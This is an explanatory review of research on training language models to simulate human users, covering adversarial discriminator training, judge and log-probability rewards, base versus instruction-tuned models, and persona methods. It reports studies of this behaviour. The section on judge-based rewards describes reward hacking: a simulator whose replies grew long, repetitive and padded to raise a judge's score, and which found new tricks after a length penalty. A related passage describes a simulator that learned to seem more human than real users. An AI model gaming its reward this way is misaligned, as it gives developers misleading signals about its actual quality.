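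Some of the fall may come from UserLM-8b making the tasks harder or leaving them incomplete. Its messages contained about 76% of the information in the original task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. It also added demands, such as example test cases, function names and rules against using Python's built-in "min" and "max". Real users also forget details and change their requirements, but a small model can do both much more often. Naous and colleagues added generation rules for this experiment to reduce noise that they attributed to the model's size.

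### DIAL's adversarial loop

UserLM-8b is trained to copy real messages, without any check on the conversations it generates. Direct Iterative Adversarial Learning (DIAL) adds such a check. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) built it to simulate users of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They first released their paper, *DIAL*, in December 2025 as *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, and the results below come from a revised version.

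The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on up to 160,000 anonymised sessions from users who had agreed to research use. The simulator sees a profile of the user, summaries of earlier sessions and a summary of the session it is about to imitate. It then goes through three rounds of this loop:

1. The simulator holds conversations with chatbots.
2. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell these conversations from real ones. After each user message, it estimates the probability that the user is real.
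3. A program finds the two user messages in each conversation that did most to make the user look simulated.
4. The simulator writes eight alternatives for each of these messages, and the discriminator scores them.
5. The program pairs the best alternative with a worse one. It keeps the pair only if the first makes the user look more real and the second makes the user look less real.
6. DPO trains the simulator to prefer the better message in each pair. The next round starts with a new discriminator, which learns from the updated simulator's conversations.

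The score for message t is the change in the discriminator's log-odds:

rₜ = log [pₜ / (1 − pₜ)] − log [pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁)],

where pₜ is the estimated probability that the user is real after that message. If a message lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, its score is −1.25. An alternative that raises it from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.44, so the two would make a valid pair.

Retraining the discriminator in each round protects diversity. Kang and colleagues point out that a model optimized to fool a fixed judge should always give the single most human-like reply. They recommend training a classifier on both real and simulated replies and retraining it after every change to the simulator. In the travel example, real users answer plainly half the time and complain a fifth of the time. If a simulator always answered plainly, an ideal discriminator with equal numbers of real and simulated users would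 give a plain reply a one-in-three chance of being real. It would give any complaint a 100% chance, so complaints would earn high scores. If the next simulator then complained 40% of the time, twice as often as people, the new discriminator would give complaints only a one-in-three chance. The simulator can keep improving its score until its proportions match those of real users.

### Fine-tuning reduces variety and DIAL restores most of it

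Zhu and colleagues measured diversity within each user's side of a session. Besides the type-token ratio, they computed the share of two-word and three-word sequences that are distinct, so a user who keeps typing "I don't know" scores low. They also computed word entropy, −Σ p(w) log p(w), where p(w) is the share of the user's words that are w. Entropy is high when a user draws on many different words instead of repeating a few. MAUVE instead compares the collection of simulated messages with the collection of real ones.

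| | Word entropy | Type-token ratio | Distinct two-word sequences | Distinct three-word sequences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 6.53 | 0.499 | 0.872 | 0.965 | – |
| **Prompted only** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 7.12 | 0.408 | 0.837 | 0.956 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.73 | 0.266 | 0.738 | 0.922 | 0.015 |
| Kimi-K2 | 7.65 | 0.416 | 0.851 | 0.965 | 0.118 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.07 | 0.390 | 0.791 | 0.914 | 0.158 |
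| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.02 | 0.268 | 0.651 | 0.831 | 0.121 |
| **Fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B** | | | | | |
| 10,000 sessions | 6.14 | 0.406 | 0.756 | 0.888 | 0.936 |
| 40,000 sessions | 6.14 | 0.430 | 0.782 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| 160,000 sessions | 6.18 | 0.382 | 0.728 | 0.867 | 0.944 |
| **Fine-tuned on 160,000 sessions, then DIAL** | | | | | |
| After round 1 | 6.38 | 0.471 | 0.839 | 0.944 | 0.963 |
| After round 2 | 6.52 | 0.439 | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.984 |
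| After round 3 | 6.51 | 0.461 | 0.841 | 0.948 | 0.974 |

The prompted models' diversity scores are a poor guide to their realism. Kimi-K2 has exactly the human share of distinct three-word sequences, yet its MAUVE score is 0.118. The prompted models also look more diverse than people by word entropy but less diverse by type-token ratio. Length probably explains this difference. Longer texts tend to have lower type-token ratios, but higher entropy because they have room for more different words. Zhu and colleagues note that the simulators differ markedly in wordiness, but they describe a length correction only for a separate measure of style.

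Adding training data first raised lexical diversity and then lowered it. The type-token ratio rose from 0.406 with 10,000 sessions to 0.430 with 40,000, then fell to 0.382 with 160,000, and both sequence measures followed the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to mode collapse, in which a model learns "common patterns at the expense of rare variations" as training continues. MAUVE, by contrast, was lowest at 40,000 sessions and highest at 160,000. The three fine-tuned checkpoints therefore show a small trade-off between distributional realism and lexical diversity, but the evidence is weak because there are only three and MAUVE varied by only 0.025.

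DIAL then improved both. After three rounds, the type-token ratio was 0.461, the two sequence measures had closed most of the gap to real users, and MAUVE was 0.974. The gains were not steady, and the type-token ratio was highest after the first round. No version matched real users on the type-token ratio or either sequence measure.

Zhu and colleagues describe DIAL as restoring diversity that supervised fine-tuning had diminished. This is true relative to the 40,000-session checkpoint, but the original Llama model scored lower than every fine-tuned version on the type-token ratio and both sequence measures. Fine-tuning therefore made the model more varied on those measures, though it stayed below the human level.

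Fine-tuning reduced diversity more clearly in a second experiment, in which Zhu and colleagues repeated the process on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations between crowd workers playing travellers and booking assistants. They used a similar Llama model and computed diversity across the whole test set, which lowers all the values. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.229 for people and 0.150 for the prompted model. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.106 while raising MAUVE from 0.071 to 0.137. Three rounds of DIAL then raised the share to 0.211 and MAUVE to 0.390. Zhu and colleagues had stopped fine-tuning after one pass through the data because further training made the simulator repeat identical sentences.

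### Whether DIAL's users pass as real

The fine-tuned simulator's messages matched real ones well as a collection, with a MAUVE score of 0.944, but the discriminator could easily identify its conversations. By the tenth turn, the correlation between the discriminator's verdicts and the truth was 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. MAUVE compared individual messages, so it could not detect a user who repeated the same phrase over a session. After three rounds of DIAL, the correlation had dropped to 0.34, though the discriminator could still tell many of the conversations apart from real ones.

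People found the task harder. Four members of the research team saw pairs of real and simulated sessions and picked the real one 67% of the time before DIAL and 55% after three rounds. The second figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, though the margin of error is large because there were only 100 pairs for each simulator.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether simulated users expose the same chatbot failures as real users. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between failure rates with simulated and real users rose from 0.53 for the fine-tuned simulator to 0.82 after two rounds of DIAL, then fell to 0.78. The KL divergence between the simulated and real mix of failures was 0.542 for the original Llama model, prompted to play the user, and 0.671 after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone made the mix slightly less realistic. Three rounds of DIAL reduced the divergence to 0.148. GPT-5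 identified the failures, and a human reviewer agreed with only 45% of those it flagged in a sample of real sessions. Still, the improvement suggests that DIAL adds variety in behaviour that matters for testing as well as in vocabulary.

### When the reward comes from a judge

Kang and colleagues warn that training a model on a judge's score can make it worse at predicting real people. They cite *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), in which Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to write the next reply in everyday English conversations. The about 76,000 training examples came from DailyDialog, a collection of conversations that people wrote to reflect daily life.

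Gandhi and colleagues compared two rewards. In one, a judge model scored how similar the simulator's reply was in meaning to the real reply and whether it contained all the real reply's information. The other was the log-probability that the simulator gave to the real reply. They tested each reward with and without letting the simulator write out its reasoning first. The table gives the average log-probability of real replies not seen in training (higher, or less negative, is better) and the simulator's win rate when two people compared its replies with the real ones.

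| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Log-probability, no reasoning (supervised fine-tuning) | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the replies became less human. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the researchers wanted. The replies were very long, repeated earlier parts of the conversation, included needless questions and sometimes gave several possible replies in parentheses. When Gandhi and colleagues added a reward based on length, the model learned other ways to hack the reward.

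The average log-probability of real replies equals −KL(P‖Q) minus a constant that depends only on how people write. Judge training therefore moved the model further from the human distribution. This does not show that the model became less diverse, because a model could also move away from human replies by writing many kinds of strange ones. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure diversity.

The −10.2 may also exaggerate the damage. A model that has planned one reply in its reasoning will give every other reply a low probability, even if it would plan a different one on the next attempt. Suppose it is equally likely to plan reply A or reply B, and then gives the planned reply a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Each reply has an overall probability of 0.5, or a log-probability of −0.69, but averaging its log-probabilities over the two plans gives −2.31. The zero win rate still shows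 that the replies themselves were poor.

Even with a perfect judge, this kind of reward may reduce diversity. If the judge in the travel example gives one point when the simulator's reply is the same kind as the recorded one, a simulator that matches the human proportions averages 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 points. One that always answers plainly averages 0.5. Log-probability has the opposite effect, because its average is highest when the simulator matches the human proportions.

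The experiment is narrower than Kang and colleagues' citation implies. The judge scored content, not whether a reply sounded human. Gandhi and colleagues had tried scoring style but dropped it because even Claude Opus 4.5's judgments of style agreed only weakly with people's. The judge they used in training was the same small model they were training, and the tricks worked less well when Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge.

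### Rewarding human-likeness itself

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, tested the more direct version. Their judge, a much larger model, sees a user's earlier messages, a real reply and a simulated reply, and rates from 1 to 7 which of the two the user wrote. A rating of 4 means it can't tell, and 7 means it is confident that the simulated reply is the real one. In early runs, the simulator learned to seem more human than the actual human. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore capped the rating s at 5:

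reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

The cap limits this form of reward hacking without removing it, because a rating of 5 still earns more than a rating of 4. In a test with 360 participants, people chose the trained simulator over the real user 57% of the time in chat, up from 49% before this stage of training, and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions, up from 41%. A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time, as the simulator was on Reddit. In chat, people went from being unable to tell the difference to slightly preferring the simulator, which is a sign that it differs from real users.

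These results are far better than those of Gandhi and colleagues, so judge-based training need not ruin a simulator. A stronger judge, a cap, a penalty for unusual length and an initial stage of supervised fine-tuning could all have helped. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that their reward beat a version of the log-probability reward, which reverses the earlier ranking. But they left out one part of the log-probability method, and they ranked the simulators mainly by judges' scores. Their main results include no measure of diversity, so it is unclear whether the simulator came to favour a few convincing styles.

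### Training on attitudes and outcomes: HumanLM and TRACER

Other researchers reward simulators for matching what a user thinks or does, with less emphasis on wording. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, argue that training a simulator to copy messages teaches it surface habits such as using emojis and can miss the user's opinion. Their simulator learns to describe six aspects of the user's state: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating. A judge scores several such descriptions on how well each fits the real reply. The simulator also writes full replies, which the judge scores on how well they match the real reply's main points. Reinforcement learning uses both scores.

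Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on six datasets, including news comments, book reviews and emails. It averaged 13.2 out of 100 for matching the main points of real replies, compared with 9.5 for the model before training and about 10.4 for training on the reply score alone. The judge model used for testing was different from the one used for training, so simple reward hacking is less likely to explain the gain. In a separate study, 111 people wrote replies to Reddit posts and rated simulated versions of them. About 77% found HumanLM's replies at least "quite natural", against 72% for the untrained model. Wu and colleagues leave diversity to future work. Their reward compares each reply with one recorded reply, so it could favour common opinions over rare ones when the user's profile doesn't show which opinion they hold.

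TRACER, which Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, developed for customer service conversations, looks at the course of the whole conversation. Supervised fine-tuning on real conversations first teaches the simulator to write the user's messages and to produce a score for the user's interest along with each one. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for ending at the same level of interest as the real user and for reaching it in a similar way. The second part is

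reward = exp[−α (D + β |T* − T|) / T] × η,

where T and T* are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, and α and β set how strict the reward is. D is the total difference between the two sequences of interest scores after an algorithm has lined them up, allowing one to move faster than the other. If the real sequence is 2, 3, 3, 5 and the simulated one is 2, 3, 5, then D is zero and only the difference in length costs anything. A simulated user who goes 2, 2, 2, 5 ends at the same point but has a D of 2. The factor η lowers the reward when the simulated user's interest barely changes, which discourages one kind of monotony within a conversation. The training also gives less credit to turns from which the conversation strays from the real course.

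Chen and colleagues found that real users gave the business their contact details in 51% of sessions, while the rate for prompted general-purpose models ranged from 6% to 80%. TRACER predicted these outcomes better than any other simulator they tested. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 11.4 points above the next best. The researchers also sorted the test sessions into 762 groups of similar users and, within each group, compared simulated and real users on conversation length and how often they gave contact details. TRACER had the smallest error in the contact-detail rates, which is evidence that its simulated users behave realistically as a group and not only in single conversations. The researchers did not measure lexical diversity, so a simulator could match the outcomes even if all its users sounded alike.

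## The same models before and after instruction tuning, in five dialogue collections

Naous and colleagues trained a simulator on real users' messages. Kang and colleagues argue for the simpler approach of using the base model itself. They compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models. In most pairs, post-training made the messages both less like human messages and less varied. The evidence is stronger for online discussion and chat with an AI than for conversations in which the user has a set task.

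### Eight attempts at the same message

The study uses five public collections. One contains Reddit threads, and two, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, contain people's chats with language models. In MultiWOZ, crowd workers book travel, and in DialOp, a person with a private list of preferences plans a trip with someone else. Kang and colleagues cut each conversation just before one of the user's messages and had each model write eight versions of that message. They used 1,024 such contexts from each of the first three collections, 807 from MultiWOZ and 306 from DialOp.

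Full results cover six pairs of base and post-trained models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Qwen3. The post-trained Qwen3 models are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and a program removed this from the output. Each base model received only the transcript, which ended with the user's label, and continued it. Each post-trained model also received an instruction to continue as the user.

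### A base model as a mixture of speakers

Kang and colleagues call a base model a "persona mixture model". Let c be the conversation so far, u the next message and z the state of the person writing it, including personality, mood and goals. The probability that a person writes u is then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

One first samples a speaker who fits the conversation, then a message from that speaker. Many different speakers usually fit the same transcript, so the messages vary widely.

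Suppose three quarters of the travel assistant's users are patient, and answer "Which dates?" plainly with probability 0.6 and vaguely with probability 0.4. The other quarter are irritated, and answer plainly with probability 0.2 and complain with probability 0.8. Together they produce the earlier proportions of 0.5 plain, 0.3 vague and 0.2 complaining. If the transcript already contains a complaint, the user must be irritated, so the probability of another complaint rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Kang and colleagues call this narrowing "binding".

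By their account, assistant training gives the model the same voice in every conversation. If that voice is the patient one, the model answers plainly 60% of the time and vaguely 40% of the time, and never complains, even after an earlier complaint. *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley dissertation that includes this work, attributes much of the reported failure of simulated users to the use of assistant-trained models.

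The formula alone can't establish this, because any distribution over messages can be written as a mixture. Establishing it requires evidence that pretraining gets the proportions about right. In theory, pretraining does so only with unlimited training on representative text, and the web is not a representative sample of people talking to chatbots.

### The probability of human text and of the model's own

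If a model matched people exactly, its messages and theirs would have about the same perplexity. The table gives the range across the six pairs. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

| | Base: human text | Base: own text | Post-trained: human text | Post-trained: own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 10.7–14.7 | 16.5–23.3 | 13.4–129.9 | 2.8–10.4 |
| WildChat | 3.6–4.3 | 5.4–9.8 | 4.1–7.0 | 1.6–9.5 |
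| LMSYS-Chat | 3.3–4.0 | 6.2–7.9 | 4.3–13.2 | 2.0–5.0 |
| MultiWOZ | 4.9–5.5 | 5.7–7.9 | 5.1–72.2 | 1.5–3.7 |
| DialOp | 10.9–12.9 | 8.1–16.6 | 12.4–194.8 | 2.2–10.0 |

In all five collections, every post-trained model gave human text a lower probability than its base model did. Most also predicted their own text far better than human text. On Reddit, for example, the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 2.8 on its own messages and 32.2 on people's. The highest perplexities come from the Qwen3 reasoning models and may be inflated, because these models normally begin with reasoning, which makes a user's message an unlikely start.

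Outside DialOp, every base model's own text was less predictable than human text, on WildChat by a factor of two in some cases, although Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near parity. This is a sign of over-dispersion. Human text is, on average, at least as predictable as a model's score for it indicates, so a model whose own text scores as even less predictable probably varies more than people do. Message length may explain part of the difference, because long texts tend to become more predictable as they go on.

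### Similarity to human messages as a collection

The next table gives MAUVE scores, which compare a whole set of model messages with the human set. Each cell shows the base model's score first and the post-trained version's second.

| | Reddit | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | MultiWOZ | DialOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
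| Mistral-24B | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.08 |

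In every pair, the base model outscores its instruction-tuned version on Reddit (by 0.24 on average), WildChat (0.27), LMSYS-Chat (0.21) and DialOp (0.27). The average gap on MultiWOZ is only 0.08, and both instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models slightly outscore their base versions there. The base models' scores are no longer near perfect on DialOp and MultiWOZ, the two collections in which the user has a set task, though DialOp's low scores may partly reflect its small sample.

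MAUVE scores the messages without the conversations they belong to, so shuffling a model's messages among the conversations would not change the model's score. A base model can therefore score 0.97 even if it often writes messages that a user might send, but not at that point in the conversation.

### What the simulated users do

Kang and colleagues used MultiWOZ to compare communicative acts, such as giving information, making a request or saying thanks. A classifier labelled the acts in each generated message. The researchers then compared how often each act, and each sequence of two or three acts, occurs in the human and simulated data. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which uses the same even blend R as the MAUVE example:

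JSD = √[½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)].

The distance is zero when the distributions are identical. For the always-plain travel simulator, the two divergences were 0.21 and 0.42 bits, which gives a distance of 0.56.

For single acts, the post-trained model was closer to people in three of the six pairs. For sequences of three acts, the base model was closer in four pairs, but the difference was sizeable only for Llama (0.346 against 0.407) and Qwen3-14B (0.331 against 0.389). In the two Qwen2.5 pairs, the instruction-tuned model was closer. These results only weakly support the claim that base models better reproduce what users do. Matching the sequences is also easier than it sounds, because the model produces only the simulated user's turn and the other acts come from the real conversation.

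In DialOp, instruction-tuned models state more of the user's preferences per message than people or base models do. In one conversation, the user's private list includes a preference for outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other person opens by asking how they are. The human and the base model both reply that they are well and say thanks. The instruction-tuned model replies that it is in town for the day and wants COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. An automatic annotator found 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message from instruction-tuned models, 0.9 to 1.2 from base models and 0.9 from people. Part of this gap arises because instruction-tuned models copy the wording of the list, while base models paraphrase it, which makes their preferences harder for the annotator to detect.

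*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with newer models and a different method. Real users revealed 56% of their goal in the first message, while two assistants prompted to play the user, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, revealed 70% to 77%.

### How much the eight messages differ

To measure sample diversity, Kang and colleagues compared the eight messages that a model wrote for the same context. One lexical measure is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. For meaning, they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many different things the messages say. A program computes the similarity between every two messages and arranges the results in a square table. The score is

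Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ),

where the λ are the eigenvalues of that table, scaled to sum to one. Eight unrelated messages score 8, and two tight clusters of four score 2.

The table shows averages over the six pairs.

| | Distinct two-word sequences: base | Post-trained | Vendi: base | Post-trained | Fall in Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96 | 0.86 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 34% |
| WildChat | 0.89 | 0.80 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 31% |
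| LMSYS-Chat | 0.89 | 0.77 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 35% |
| MultiWOZ | 0.89 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 43% |
| DialOp | 0.95 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 46% |

The Vendi score fell in all thirty comparisons and fell most in the task-oriented collections. The true fall may be larger, because the researchers removed exact duplicates, the most extreme form of repetition, before scoring.

Instruction tuning can still make wording more diverse while making meaning less diverse. On WildChat, Mistral's instruction-tuned version had a higher proportion of distinct two-word sequences than its base version (0.93 against 0.89), but a lower Vendi score (5.5 against 6.0) and a lower MAUVE score (0.62 against 0.97).

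These scores have no human baseline because each context comes with only one real message, so it's unknown how much messages from eight different people would vary. The results show that base models are more diverse than post-trained ones, but not that they match human diversity. The perplexities suggest that their diversity may be too high.

The results for the post-trained Qwen models also show that a set of messages can look human without much sample diversity. On WildChat, Qwen3-14B had a higher MAUVE score than Qwen2.5-14B (0.87 against 0.50) but a lower Vendi score (3.3 against 4.0). MAUVE takes one message from each of 1,024 conversations, so a model that always generates the same message in a given conversation can still score well if its messages vary between conversations.

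### Tandem models

Base models sometimes wander off topic. In one WildChat conversation, the user has asked whether the assistant is ChatGPT 4. The real user's next message asks which version it is, but Mistral's base model instead writes "How can we make you the me?" Kang and colleagues also warn that a base model can lose track of the speaker's aims over a long conversation. Their experiment can't measure this, because the model always continues a real conversation rather than one containing its own earlier messages.

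Their remedy is a tandem model. The base model proposes several messages and an instruction-tuned model picks one, copying it word for word:

û = argmax s(u, c), over the proposed messages u.

Here s is the selector's judgment of how well a message fits the conversation. The selector may not rewrite the proposed messages, which keeps the assistant's voice out of the text. In one version, it first sets out the user's beliefs, desires and intentions, then scores the proposals. In another, it takes the first proposal that meets every item on a checklist.

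The choice between these rules could greatly affect diversity. Suppose the base model in the travel example proposes four messages, and the selector picks a plain answer whenever there is one. The chance that none of the four is a plain answer is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, so the tandem answers plainly 94% of the time instead of 50%. Taking the first acceptable message avoids this if the checklist rules out only off-topic messages, because the remaining kinds keep their original proportions. The reported scores do not distinguish between the two rules.

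The table shows what happened when the post-trained Qwen3-14B selected among proposals from Mistral's base model.

| | MAUVE: base alone | Tandem | Vendi: base alone | Tandem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.97 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.94 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 | 0.87 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| DialOp | 0.59 | 0.57 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Selection reduced diversity in every collection, and on MultiWOZ it brought the Vendi score almost down to that of Mistral's instruction-tuned version (3.9). But this tandem matched human communicative acts better than any other system, with a distance of 0.280 for sequences of three acts, against 0.310 for the next best. On MultiWOZ it also came much closer to the human collection, so realism rose there as diversity fell. If the base model was more varied than people, some of the variety it lost was not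 present in human dialogue.

The MultiWOZ gain did not hold when Qwen3-14B's base model made the proposals; the same selector then lowered MAUVE from 0.71 to 0.40. Kang and colleagues do not explain this drop. They conclude that tandem models have the best overall accuracy and diversity, but the base models alone were more diverse on every collection and had equal or higher MAUVE scores on several.

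Other researchers combine the two kinds of model differently. In *BARE* (2025), a base model writes a draft and an instruction-tuned model rewrites it. The method is meant to create training data, such as maths problems, where an assistant's voice does no harm. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) switch between the models within a single reply. In one version, the base model writes the next word when its top choice has a low probability, meaning that many continuations are plausible, and the instruction-tuned model writes all the other words.

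Wang, Yang and colleagues began with a comparison that appears to show the opposite of the Berkeley result. They sampled ten replies to each open-ended WildChat prompt. The base version of Llama-3-8B gave 8.13 different answers on average, and a reward model scored their quality at 1.28. The instruction-tuned version gave only 2.58 different answers but scored 7.62. Diversity and quality therefore trade off steeply when the model acts as an assistant. When it writes the user's side, the reference is human text, and the more diverse model usually does better on quality too.

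### Training a simulator to keep its aim

Gul and colleagues address the same weakness through training. To build their simulator, UserLM-2.0, they fine-tuned a Llama model on messages from WildChat users, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for conveying the whole goal, ending the conversation at the right time and fooling a regularly retrained discriminator. They count a conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the goal, ends properly, avoids basic errors and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, up from 27.8% before reinforcement learning. The rate was 13.0% for the older UserLM-8B and 80.2% for real conversations.

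They say that training improved the simulator's grasp of its goal without making it less natural. However, their strictest detector, which they trained separately for each simulator, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 25.3% probability of being real before reinforcement learning and 9.4% after. The overall pass rate still rose because the conversations fooled the commercial detector Pangram more often. The simulator became more useful, but staying on task evidently left a recognisable pattern.

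### Backstories and samples of a person's speech

A base model that draws a new speaker for every message suits a simulated crowd, but a long conversation needs one consistent person. Kang and colleagues argue that a short list of traits isn't enough to define that person, because thousands of different people fit it. If two runs start from the same list, the model may fill in the missing details differently and portray a different person in each.

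One solution is to put a life story before the conversation. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) had base models write about 10,000 such stories in answer to "Tell me about yourself." They asked each simulated narrator demographic questions and matched the narrators to real respondents in three Pew surveys. With Llama-3-70B, life stories produced answers slightly closer to the real distribution than lists of traits did. On one survey the distance fell from 0.238 to 0.227, while two random halves of the real respondents differed by 0.057. With Mixtral, a short biography built from traits did better than the life stories on two of the three surveys.

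*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) lengthened the stories into interviews and used an instruction-tuned model to reject bad answers. This was an early form of the tandem idea. The rejected text included computer code and a credit for hurdy-gurdy sounds. Filtering reduced the distance between simulated and real survey answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

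Their results also include a system built on GPT-4o that came close to the real gap between how the parties rate each other's members (1.26 against 1.63 for Democrats). But its effect size, which divides the gap by the spread of answers, was 3.63, compared with 2.21 for people, so its spread was about half the human one. The simulated partisans disagreed with the other party about as much as real ones do, but their answers varied far too little within their own party.

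The newer Berkeley study proposes short samples of a person's own messages as an alternative to backstories. It does not compare the same model with and without them, so it is unclear how much they help. In a partial test in *UXBench Pro* (2026), retrieving a user's past messages made the simulated wording more similar to the real user's for 11 of 12 underlying models, but each measure of feedback behaviour improved for only 3 of 10. Such samples seem to help models reproduce a person's style more readily than their reactions.

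### Different prompts, small models and newer ones

Kang and colleagues say that matched pairs isolate the effect of instruction tuning, but the base and instruction-tuned models also had different prompts. For chats with an AI, the instruction-tuned models were told little more than to continue naturally as the user. A more detailed instruction, asking for short messages and occasional typos, might have narrowed the gap. No condition gave an instruction-tuned model the bare transcript. The base models' pretraining data may also have included some of these public conversations, though the instruction-tuned versions would share that advantage.

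The models tested on the five dialogue collections have 7 to 24 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, provide evidence on prompts, size and age from another kind of task. They measured the probability that models gave to the choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models did better in almost every comparison, including at around 70 billion parameters, and the result held across prompt formats. The average effect of instruction tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

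Binz and colleagues also found that models' most likely answers matched people's choices less often after post-training than before. This wouldn't happen if post-training only made models more consistent, so it moves their behaviour away from people's as well as narrowing it. Adding a participant's age, education and similar details to the prompt barely changed the predictions of models with or without post-training, which fits the argument that short lists of traits don't identify a person.

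The newest assistants still rarely pass as human when prompted to play users. In Gul and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6-Sol did best among six prompted assistants, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed as human with any of the three detectors.

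## Twenty-four user simulators compared with real users in coding and writing

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users over whole conversations, rather than single messages as Kang and colleagues did. Whole conversations can reveal habits such as thanking the assistant after every answer. For all 24 simulators, the distribution of behavior was far from that of real users. Part of the gap is a lack of diversity, but at least one of the best simulators also often behaves in ways that real users seldom do.

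### Sorting users into 500 kinds of behaviour

The May 2026 study uses 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, each with a short summary of the user's goal. Every simulator received the same goals and pursued them in conversation with Qwen3.5-122B, an open model that played the assistant. The simulators were prompted to make typos, be a little lazy and spread information over several turns, without overdoing any of this.

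The comparison then has four steps:

1. A language model describes how the user behaves in each conversation, real or simulated. It covers six facets: requests, responses to the assistant, background information, communication style, and two standard classifications of "dialogue acts", which are the things a message does, such as informing, rejecting or thanking. The descriptions leave out the topic, so a user who curtly demands a bug fix can match one who curtly demands a new poem.
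2. A second model turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for similar descriptions.
3. An algorithm sorts the real and simulated users together into 500 clusters.
4. A program compares the share of real users in each cluster with the share of simulated users.

The main score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that Kang and colleagues used for communicative acts. The reported values are consistent with natural logarithms, which give a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 0.69 (no overlap). On this scale, the travel simulator that always answers plainly would score 0.22.

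For a baseline, Mehri and colleagues matched each conversation with one in which a different real user had a similar goal. The two groups of real users differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. Two samples of 5,000 spread over 500 clusters would differ by roughly 0.025 by chance alone, so the groups were about as alike as they could be on this measure.

Fifteen graduate students checked the clusters by picking the odd one out from sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the clusters group descriptions that people also find similar. The students did not see the conversations, so this test cannot show whether the descriptions were accurate.

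The ranking of simulators barely changed with different clustering methods or numbers of clusters, and changed only moderately with different models for turning descriptions into numbers. Clustering the raw coding conversations instead of the descriptions mattered much more, and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.427 to 0.042. Mehri and colleagues argue that raw text looks similar because the topics are the same, which is plausible, since each simulator has a real user's goal. But UserLM-8b came last of the 24 on raw coding conversations and seventh on the descriptions, so the ranking depends on what counts as behaviour.

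### Large gaps from real users

The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users for some of the simulators. Lower is better.

| | Coding | Writing |
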